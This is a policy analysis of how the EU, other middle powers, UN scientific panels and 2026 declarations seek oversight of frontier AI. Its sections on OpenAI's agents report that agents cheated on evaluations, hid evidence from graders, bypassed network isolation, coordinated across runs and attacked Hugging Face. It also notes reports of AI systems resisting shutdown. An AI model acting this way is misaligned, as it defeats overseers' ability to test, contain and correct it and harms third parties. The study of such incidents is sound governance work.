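It is less clear whether developers must use outside testers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in November that the Act requires outside experts to test very capable models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Schwab and colleagues, however, conclude that the EU's rules do not require outside testing. Virkkunen may have been referring to the Code. If Schwab and colleagues are right, a developer that has not signed the Code could probably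 meet the testing duty with its own staff.

### Which powers are in force

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with extra time for models that were already on the market. The Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the powers the Commission gained, and the table also shows how far it had used them on frontier developers by early December.

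| Power | What the Commission may do | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers | Used since August 2026 |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Obtain access to a model and test it | None announced |
| Correction (Article 93) | Require safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
| Fines | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | None announced |

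The EU has postponed part of the AI Act. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, delayed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. These rules cover uses of AI such as hiring or medical devices. The delay does not affect Articles 91 to 93, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Omnibus also gave the AI Office the added job of supervising products that a developer builds on its own model.

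The Commission already has the legal power to test models, but it is still developing the means to do so. It is building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, and is in contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It has hired METR to help with methods for assessing loss-of-control risk. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

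For now the AI Office depends heavily on what developers tell it. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that developers still partly decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. She proposes a public classification of these choices so the AI Office could compare them across companies. Hungary has gone further and proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

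### The first requests and the summer's escapes

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Some news accounts merged the two sets, which made the safety inquiry look much larger than it probably was.

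The Commission sent a second round of questions, about the summer's break-ins by agents during testing, only to OpenAI and Anthropic. Accounts differ on whether this was in October or early November. In OpenAI's case, more than 700 agents had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, and what the companies had changed since. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

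Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that developers do not always know what their agents are doing. This seriously weakens a system built on self-reporting, because companies cannot report what they have not noticed.

In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Such requests are the mildest of the EU's powers over frontier developers and the only one it has used so far.

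A formal case would depend partly on whether the Act applies to a model before its release. Zhang Ying, writing on the Chinese site Huxiu in September 2026, argues that it mostly does not. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in internal tests. The Commission could respond that Article 55 also covers risks that arise from developing a model, and that the duty to notify begins during development. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

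If Zhang is right, a market state gains authority only when a developer decides to sell there, and has no say over the more capable systems that companies keep for themselves. Even if the Commission wins, a developer that never intends to offer a model in Europe could still avoid the Commission's authority, as Anthropic might have with the US-only Mythos 5.1.

### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

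The EU is an exception among places that use frontier models without building them. Schwab and colleagues compared it with nineteen other "AI middle-powers", meaning jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but have some influence as markets or rule-makers. The others include France, Japan, Britain, Kenya, Nigeria and Peru. France is in the group because models from the French company Mistral fall below the study's computing threshold for the frontier.

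Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites for rules that address general-purpose AI or its particular risks. They looked for four things: duties to assess large-scale risks, ways to evaluate models or verify claims about them, prohibitions and the means to detect breaches, and duties to report serious incidents. They broke each document into provisions and recorded who had to do what under each one and whether it was binding. If a completed search found nothing, they recorded that as a result too. Outside experts checked the findings for every jurisdiction.

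The search found 101 documents with 382 relevant provisions. Only 85 of these, or 22%, were in binding law. The EU had 26 of the binding provisions and Brazil had 18, together more than half, while ten jurisdictions had none of their own. Many of the binding provisions have little to do with catastrophic risk. Britain's twelve, for instance, are all in laws on online safety and on crime and policing, and none puts a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

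The sixteen jurisdictions studied have 136 provisions on AI evaluation, but only six are binding. Two thirds of the 136 involve organisations assessing themselves. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds.

According to the study's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but the detailed findings also list Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as a binding evaluation provision that applies to developers. Korea's stricter duties cover only state-of-the-art models that pose a severe risk and were trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore fall under the EU's systemic-risk rules but not Korea's stricter duties. The EU is the only jurisdiction in the study with a binding duty in force for developers to report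 serious incidents.

These counts should be interpreted cautiously. Schwab and colleagues built their categories partly from the AI Act, so, as they acknowledge, the EU could be expected to fit them best. Counting provisions also gives a long list of minor duties more weight than one strong rule. The study left out defence and national security, where some of the most relevant rules may be secret, and it recorded what documents require rather than how companies behave.

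### Japan, Singapore, Chile and Kenya

Japan has 25 of the provisions, none of them legally binding. But its government buys a lot of software, and its June 2026 purchasing guideline requires suppliers of generative AI to complete check sheets. The guideline also calls for verification before a system goes into use and after a major model update. An expert told the researchers that companies understand a Japanese ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The purchasing guideline gives Japan influence without a statute, but only over companies that want to sell to the government.

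Singapore publishes testing methods and leaves others to apply them. Its AI Verify toolkit names specific technical attacks to test for, which few governments' toolkits do. A separate framework proposes a basic set of safety tests and, eventually, accreditation for testers. Developers are not required to follow any of this guidance. The firmest commitment is the government's promise, in its 2023 strategy, to test frontier models itself.

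Chile has tried to follow the EU more closely. A bill its government sent to the legislature in 2024 contains four mandatory evaluation provisions for companies that supply or use AI. Two Chilean experts expected the bill to go no further in its present form. One said that academics, businesses and civil society groups had opposed the government's revised text at public hearings. Both noted that the administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported the bill.

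Kenya has no binding rules on general-purpose AI, but its 2026 bill is among the most demanding in the study. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, a regulator would accredit outside auditors, and a new commissioner would have enforcement powers. The bill was still in committee when the research ended. If it passes, Kenya will have a legal right to answers from foreign developers, though a company could leave Kenya's market much more easily than Europe's.

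### Do EU rules reach models sold elsewhere?

Countries without such laws might benefit from the EU's anyway. Companies tend to follow EU rules worldwide because running one system is cheaper than running two, which is known as the "Brussels effect". EU policymakers relied on this effect when they designed the AI Act as a model for the world, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders*.

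Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether EU rules will shape the AI models that companies release elsewhere. Iradukunda argued in 2025 that they are likely to, at least for companies that signed the Code of Practice. The Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and making a different model for each market would cost too much, so these companies would release the European version everywhere.

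Christoph argued in 2026 that AI differs from data protection, where the Brussels effect was strongest. Companies rebuilt their data systems to comply with the EU's privacy law, and then had little reason to keep weaker ones for other countries. An AI company can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork, giving European customers full risk assessments and others the legal minimum. The second tier costs almost nothing because the expensive part, training the model, is already done.

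Christoph and Iradukunda disagree less about frontier models than about AI in general. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models because reducing their risks may eventually require changing the models themselves, and thinks EU rules could shape them if the EU specifies its requirements early enough. Iradukunda's argument is stronger for protections trained into a model's weights than for filters that run alongside it, because developers already switch these filters off for trusted testers and could presumably vary them by country.

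Other countries will probably get only some of the benefits of the EU's evaluations. If a test for the AI Office uncovers a danger and the developer retrains the model, a hospital in Nairobi that uses it is safer too. But the test report goes to the AI Office, and the developer isn't obliged to send Kenya a copy. Iradukunda suggests that other countries collect their own incident data and share it with the AI Office, which has powers they lack. Kenya could then report a problem it found, but the EU would decide whether to act on it.

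Other legislatures have not copied the EU's approach much either. When they borrow from the AI Act, they mostly take its categories for high-risk uses. Schwab and colleagues found no legislature that had adopted the Act's class of general-purpose models by name, although Korea's computing threshold is similar in kind.

### The case for governing use instead

Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, thinks such states should stop trying to influence how American and Chinese companies develop frontier models. He accepts that rules for entering a vital market can in effect regulate development, and he calls the Code's safety chapter a very effective tool. But he objects on political grounds that once a rule becomes burdensome, a developer can ask the US government for help, and European governments have to fear retaliation. He argues that EU technology law used to work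 because few politicians outside Brussels were paying attention, but AI is now too prominent to escape their notice.

He also thinks the attempt does harm, because it makes safety rules look like a foreign imposition to Americans and uses up bargaining power that smaller countries need for their own interests. He recommends that these countries prepare for the models' effects by strengthening defences against misuse, investing in protective technology and planning for economic disruption. In a later interview with Reed, Leicht argued that allied democracies should build their own frontier models, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. If they succeeded, they would become home states and could test their own models before release, but they would still be exposed to other countries' models.

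Schwab and colleagues reply that most of these states have already made the change Leicht recommends. The great majority of their rules concern how public bodies, online platforms and banks use AI. They suggest treating this as a different design rather than a failed attempt to govern models. They also think these states could move fairly easily from the evaluation they already do to evaluation with consequences, because a government can give its own institute the power to act on its findings without waiting for an international agreement.

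The reply answers only part of the argument. The study shows that governments write rules about use, but not that those rules protect anyone, and it did not measure the defences Leicht cares about most. Rules on use, like bans on sales, do not stop an attacker abroad. Leicht's approach also has a gap. A government preparing its defences needs to know what the next model can do, and it would depend on the developer or another government to tell it.

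The Commission has not yet seriously tested his prediction about enforcement. Answering questions is a small burden for a developer, but an order to withdraw a model or a fine of 3% of turnover would give it a strong reason to ask Washington for help. Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings could raise tensions with President Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

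## Scientific panels that assess the evidence for all states

A government that cannot test frontier models has to learn about them from someone else. Two international bodies of scientists try to help by reading research papers, company reports and outside investigations and telling governments what the evidence supports, though they do not test models themselves. One writes the International AI Safety Report, which comes out about once a year. The other, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, also publishes short briefs on particular events.

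### The International AI Safety Report

World leaders asked for the International AI Safety Report at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the project, and a team of more than 30 people writes the report. They published the second edition in February 2026. The British AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec that Bengio founded.

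Governments can comment on the report but do not approve it. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate experts to an advisory panel, which reads a full draft and gives technical feedback. Senior researchers, civil society groups and companies also comment, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did so for the 2026 edition. The writers decide which comments to accept, and they make no policy recommendations. The published list of nominating countries includes China, India and Kenya but not the United States, although many researchers at American institutions helped write or review the text.

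The 2026 edition concludes that reliable pre-deployment testing has become harder because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing frontier risks in 2025, but most such measures are voluntary. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

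Legislatures use the report. Britain's House of Lords Library, for example, cites it in a briefing that covers loss of control. But an annual report goes out of date quickly. Five months after the 2026 edition judged that no system was yet capable of a real loss of control, OpenAI disclosed an incident that gave reason to reconsider that judgment.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The panel covers the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. It describes its job as documenting where scientists agree and disagree, in a way that is relevant to policy without prescribing it.

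The UN Secretary-General shortlists experts, and the General Assembly appoints the 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The Assembly voted on them in February 2026. According to Newswav's *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, Secretary-General António Guterres said the panel would let all countries engage "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity. Bengio also chairs this panel, with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

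The panel's reports inform the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum that first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will meet next in New York in May 2027. In its preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, the panel warned that some AI systems had resisted human attempts to shut them down, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw. According to *AI explained*, from the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), the panel also noted that developers carry out many safety assessments themselves and that the world's more than 40 AI governance frameworks are rarely tested to see if they work.

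Older scientific panels give governments more control and take much longer. The table compares the two AI bodies with the UN's panel on climate change (IPCC) and its counterpart on biodiversity (IPBES).

| Body | What governments do | Time per assessment |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Help set the questions, review drafts, approve the summary | Six to seven years |
| IPBES | Help set the questions, review drafts, approve the summary | About three years |
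| International AI Safety Report | Nominate experts who comment on a draft | About a year |
| UN panel on AI | Appoint the members | A year for a full report, much less for a brief |

The figures for the older panels come from Tony Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations). Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations. He recalls that the bloc wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel's administration and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The negotiators settled on a vague resolution that did not even set out how the panel should adopt its rules of procedure.

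The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that one of the panel's working groups propose thresholds for evaluating capabilities and risk, which would have brought the panel closer to setting standards. A panel that is not allowed to prescribe policy could still describe possible thresholds, but governments would have to adopt them.

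### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a model evaluation. The agents had been working on hacking exercises, some of which OpenAI's researchers had accidentally made impossible, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, which carries a New York Times story. The agents found a way to get a passing score anyway. They then wrongly concluded that the grading system would fail them for cheating and worked together to hide what they had done. This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face.

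The activity ran from May to July, and no human directed the individual steps. The agents bypassed restrictions on their network access, communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and compromised parts of both companies' systems. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in the period that outside investigators examined. About 700 agents took part in the attack itself. Some agents accepted failure on their own task to gain information for the others.

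### How the panel learned what happened

The UN panel had no direct access to the agents or their logs. It relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, wider research, and an investigation by METR and the safety research group Redwood Research. The quality of the panel's account therefore depended largely on what OpenAI had let three investigators see.

OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days from 29 July, then asked them back twice. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days on the premises in total. They could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices. Cotra told the New York Times that it took them until the last day to understand how the agents had organised themselves.

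The company eventually shared more than 1,000 very long transcripts, far too many to read by hand in the time available. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators therefore relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. They noticed no case of the model lying in its analysis, but were not confident they would have caught it. Wijk said the AI analysis often accepted the agents' own reasoning too readily.

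The investigation also covered only part of the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI limited it to 7–13 July, while the investigators give 26 June to 13 July. Either way, it missed the early weeks and what came after the attack. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, thought the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably more important for judging the incident's severity and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. OpenAI's own report covered the full two months, but in less depth.

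OpenAI did support the publication of the outside findings. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the redactions they note, the company removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. Readers can therefore trust the published account more than a company's report alone. But OpenAI chose the investigators and decided what they could look at.

### What the panel concluded

The panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September, two months after OpenAI's disclosure and less than four weeks after the investigators' report. It distinguishes ordinary mistakes from misalignment, in which a capable system's actions consistently serve a goal that conflicts with what its user intends. Better training in planning and problem-solving can reduce mistakes but can worsen misalignment, because the system gets better at pursuing the wrong goal. According to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack,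 UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the panel found that the agents had collectively pursued a goal their developers had not assigned, which was to cheat on the evaluation and hide the evidence.

In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release for the brief, Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had now come together in a real system. The International AI Safety Report had listed much the same conditions, but its evidence for misaligned goals came mostly from laboratory studies.

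The panel concluded that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity, since network isolation, login credential handling, monitoring and the company's response had all failed at once. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide that they did so. If so, safeguards that work now may fail once agents can understand and plan around them.

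The incident is better evidence for the security lesson than for the claim about training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had said in July that finding the root cause of such behaviour requires outsiders to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The published accounts of the OpenAI visits describe a much more limited investigation, in which investigators read transcripts. The panel could draw on other research into how training produces unwanted goals, but it could not trace these agents' behaviour to a particular part of their training.

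*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments, but does not recommend a policy. The panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen. It cautions that this uncertainty is not evidence that people will stay in control, and that stopping some agents does not show that humans could stop more capable ones.

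Panel members were similarly cautious in public. Several warned against apocalyptic language about AI at an event in New York on the day of publication, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, on which experts still disagree. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that Guterres endorsed the brief and encouraged experts from developers and national institutes to engage with it, and that 22 countries issued a declaration on human control of AI the same day.

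### Misalignment or mismanagement?

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treated a company's failure as a technical mystery. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. The company gave them a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and left its rules weak or unenforced, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They also think the panel read too much into the agents' messages, for instance when it wrote that agents "willingly" took risks for the group. They say a model's text shows only what is plausible given its training data and prompt, and is not evidence of intention. They would rely on corporate liability, which gives grounds for action without depending on contested claims about catastrophe.

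In July, Salvaggio (2026) made a related complaint about the preliminary report in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. The panel defined AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning the people who design them. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had referred to human-defined objectives in the definition it adopted in 2019.

The panel addressed some of this in the brief itself. It named poor security as the first lesson. It said words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, which results from companies' choices about training, evaluation and deployment. On liability, it pointed out that courts would struggle to decide what caused a loss and what counts as reasonable care, and that some losses would be too large for one company to cover.

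The critics are right that the panel's language sometimes went beyond its own disclaimer. But the case for concern also rests on what the agents did, which the logs record along with what they wrote. A program that hides its cheating from a grader is a problem for evaluators whether or not it has intentions. METR had documented 44 cases at several major developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Bengio takes such a pattern as a sign that something is wrong with training, while the critics take it as a sign that several companies test carelessly. The number of cases does little to settle this disagreement, because it fits both explanations and both could be true.

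The disagreement affects what governments should do. If careless security was the main cause, the home state could deal with it through ordinary security rules, inspections and lawsuits. If training was the cause, better security would only contain the problem for a while, and someone outside the company would need to examine how it trains its models. That requires far deeper access to an American model than any government outside the United States can now count on.

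### Can governments trust the panels to be independent?

Governments that cannot check the science themselves have to rely on the scientists who assess it. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that the UN panel has not given these governments enough reason to trust it. The panel names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions of the funding. It had published no declarations of its members' interests. Tucker and colleagues also note that the panel warns against relying on developers' assessments of their own models, yet bases many of its claims about capabilities on developers' evidence.

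In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies.

The UN responds that members serve in a personal capacity, that the secretariat does not direct their scientific work, and that nobody at the UN reviews or approves the findings. This protects the panel from influence by UN officials but does little about influence from companies and donors. Still, the July critics say that missing declarations are not evidence of capture, and they do not doubt the members' integrity. Experts from industry also know things about frontier models that outsiders do not. The critics propose fairly modest remedies: publishing members'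 interests, creating a standing committee with rules on when a member must step aside, pooling the funding, and explaining how the panel reaches conclusions when members disagree. The preliminary report says only that no member endorses every point, so governments cannot tell from it which points the experts disputed.

Similar questions arise about the International AI Safety Report. In April 2025 the British government gave notice that it would award Mila a £720,000 contract without competition, citing Bengio's role as the report's chair. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, adds that Bengio sits on the advisory board of a research programme that funds a project he leads. Kahl objects that nobody has been shown to check how these roles interact, even if each is properly run.

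Bengio chairs both bodies, and they read much of the same literature, so they could easily make the same mistakes. A finding that appears in both publications is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if the groups were independent. National institutes could also share mistakes if they all used the same test.

### What the panels can and cannot do for governments

The panels help with two of the six tasks in an evaluation, judging results and informing others, and they can do this for far more countries than a national institute can. A health ministry in Nairobi can read the same assessment as one in London. The UN panel's members come from every region and are appointed by an assembly in which each UN member has a vote. The panel observed that AI failures can cross borders and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. A body that collects incident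 reports from everywhere could notice a pattern sooner, if companies publish those reports.

The first brief shows that such a body can also respond fairly quickly. It took two months, which is very fast by the climate panel's standards but too slow to warn network operators during an attack. The panel that issued the brief accepted less review in exchange for speed. Its thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, and it released this one as an "advance unedited version".

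Speed did not help the panel get information, because it could only start from what others had published. Even Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, had to ask for more. Four days after the disclosure, its chief executive, Clement Delangue, urged OpenAI to adopt "radical transparency" and release the details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. If OpenAI had kept the logs to itself, the panel could have done little more than report that OpenAI had withheld them.

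The panels also cannot delay a release, require a developer to fix a problem, or check that it has. If the UN panel asked OpenAI for documents about the break-ins, the company could refuse without breaking any rule, whereas it has to answer the European Commission's questions about them.

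## The declarations of September and November 2026

The UN panel can describe options for governments but cannot choose among them. In the autumn of 2026, two groups of political leaders tried to agree on what to do next. On 21 September, the day the panel published its brief on AI agents, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". On 9 November, six governments and ten AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Neither declaration is legally binding, and the United States and China did not sign either of them.

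### The September call

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, started the first declaration, according to the President of Finland's press release *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Two months earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that on 8 September a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Within days, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development.

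The leaders did not ask for a slowdown. They made separate requests to three groups, which the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives in full:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
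- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution. It would be able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The leaders asked companies, not legislatures, to make testing "mandatory". A company can require its staff to run tests, but it can also rewrite its protocol when a rival gets ahead. A legal duty would have to come from governments. The EU already has one, and Kenya's bill would create another, but the leaders did not promise to pass such laws.

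The request to UN members is the most ambitious of the three and the most cautiously worded. It asks states only to "explore" an institution that would "enable" verification, which could mean anything from inspecting a developer to publishing advice on how others might inspect one. The leaders also did not say who would detect that a model had crossed a threshold. A result like the British institute's in December, when two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network, might well justify a meeting of states. But the request would not require anyone to report such a result to the institution, and the states that met would have no agreed powers.

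Twenty-two people signed, though some news accounts speak of 22 countries. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Leaders from five of the Network's ten members signed: Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore. Other leaders may still add their names, but the list on the Finnish president's website has only the original 22.

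Not all the supporters were eager to lead. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, had called for a global "technology stability" body a few days earlier (CityNews, *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world*, 2026). When reporters asked his AI minister, Evan Solomon, whether Canada was leading the international effort, he pointed to domestic legislation and to Canada's funding of Yoshua Bengio's research (Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). In October about 400 scientists signed a letter asking for an international body, a firmer request than asking states to explore one.

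### The Paris Call

The second declaration came out of a meeting of about 50 participants that President Emmanuel Macron held in Paris and by video. The main difference from the September call is that companies signed it alongside governments.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists ten companies as signatories: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) gives the impression that seven signed, but seven is the number that took part in the meeting. Several of the signatories do not build frontier models. For example, Hugging Face mainly hosts other developers' models, and Synthesia makes video software.

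The six governments that signed are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. Four civil society groups also signed, including LawZero, Bengio's research nonprofit. In September, Canada and Germany had announced an investment of up to $300 million in LawZero's work, so one signatory, Canada, partly funds another. Bengio also chairs the UN panel, which is not supposed to prescribe policy, and critics of his overlapping roles could reasonably object to LawZero's signature too.

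The French presidency (Élysée) published the declaration as *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). The French title uses only *sécurité*, which covers both "safety" and "security". The official English copies differ slightly. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas where the signatories want urgent results, but the Canadian copy omits the word. This may be an editing slip, but it is unfortunate because, without verification, outsiders cannot tell whether the signatories have kept their other promises.

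The main commitments, some of which come from a summary of the Élysée's communiqué in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, are as follows.

- Governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It will focus on cyberattack, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control.
- The signatories will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a shared public repository.
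- They will strengthen early warning and the reporting of serious incidents, and study whether to set up a dedicated international mechanism for this.
- Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and will build in ways to shut them down.
- Governments will open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

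The Paris signatories expect the Network to help make evaluation methods and results comparable between countries. But only two of its ten members, Canada and France, signed. Britain, which coordinates the Network, did not. The Network's members could still do the work, since much of it resembles what they already do, but they have not agreed to do it for the signatories, and they left tests of agents and safeguards out of their first guidance.

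All parties also promised to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. The parties did not specify which nation's authorities are competent. If OpenAI sells a model in Paris, American and European officials could both claim authority over it. The wording would also permit mutual recognition, since France could recognise an American standard instead of writing its own. The oversight is to run "across the model lifecycle", which would include internal testing. That may go further than existing law, since on one reading the EU's AI Act does not cover internal testing.

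The public repository would help most with ordinary scientific problems. Small institutes could reuse test software and see how others had run their evaluations. The repository would help less with catastrophic risk, where the most useful findings are often the most sensitive, and each signatory would apparently decide for itself what to hold back. If the repository also included benchmarks, developers might train their next models on the answers, so the signatories would need to keep some tests private or replace them often.

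The promise on liability addresses a gap, because a victim in one country has no clear way to get compensation for harm caused by a model developed in another. But the six governments have promised only to clarify the law. They can change the rules in their own courts, though most frontier developers are based elsewhere.

### Who stayed out

The drop from 20 countries in September to six in November probably reflects who was at the meeting rather than a loss of support. ABC Color names the leaders who took part, and five of them came from countries that had backed the September call. All five countries signed again. France was the only new signatory. Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain took part without signing.

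The United States opposed the whole approach. On 22 September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did join the Paris discussions (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*), so the US government was willing to discuss the subject in a group, but it preferred to pursue it directly with China. Senior officials from the two countries had pledged further talks on AI safety the day before the September call.

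China had signed two earlier declarations, at Bletchley in 2023 and at the Paris AI summit of February 2025. The United States and Britain refused to sign the second. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, the US government reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment, while a British spokesperson said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on national security. The September and November texts concentrate on security, which should have suited both governments better, but neither joined.

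Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on risk assessment and offered to share the experience of Japan's institute. She stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, which fits Japan's preference for guidance over binding rules.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, likewise offered the expertise of the British institute. His government has been working through smaller partnerships, such as the one with Canada that the two countries renewed on 13 October (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026). Britain had regained access to unreleased American models only days earlier, so it had good reason not to annoy the US government, though this is a guess about its motives.

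Burnham also wants to make AI a leading priority of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The G20, a forum of large economies, includes both the United States and China, so Britain could put its proposals to the two governments that matter most. But the G20 works by consensus, so any statement would need the Trump administration's agreement and would probably be weaker than the September call, at least on international oversight. Only five of the 20 countries behind that call are G20 members: Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye. Non-members such as Norway, Finland and Kenya would depend on others to speak for them.

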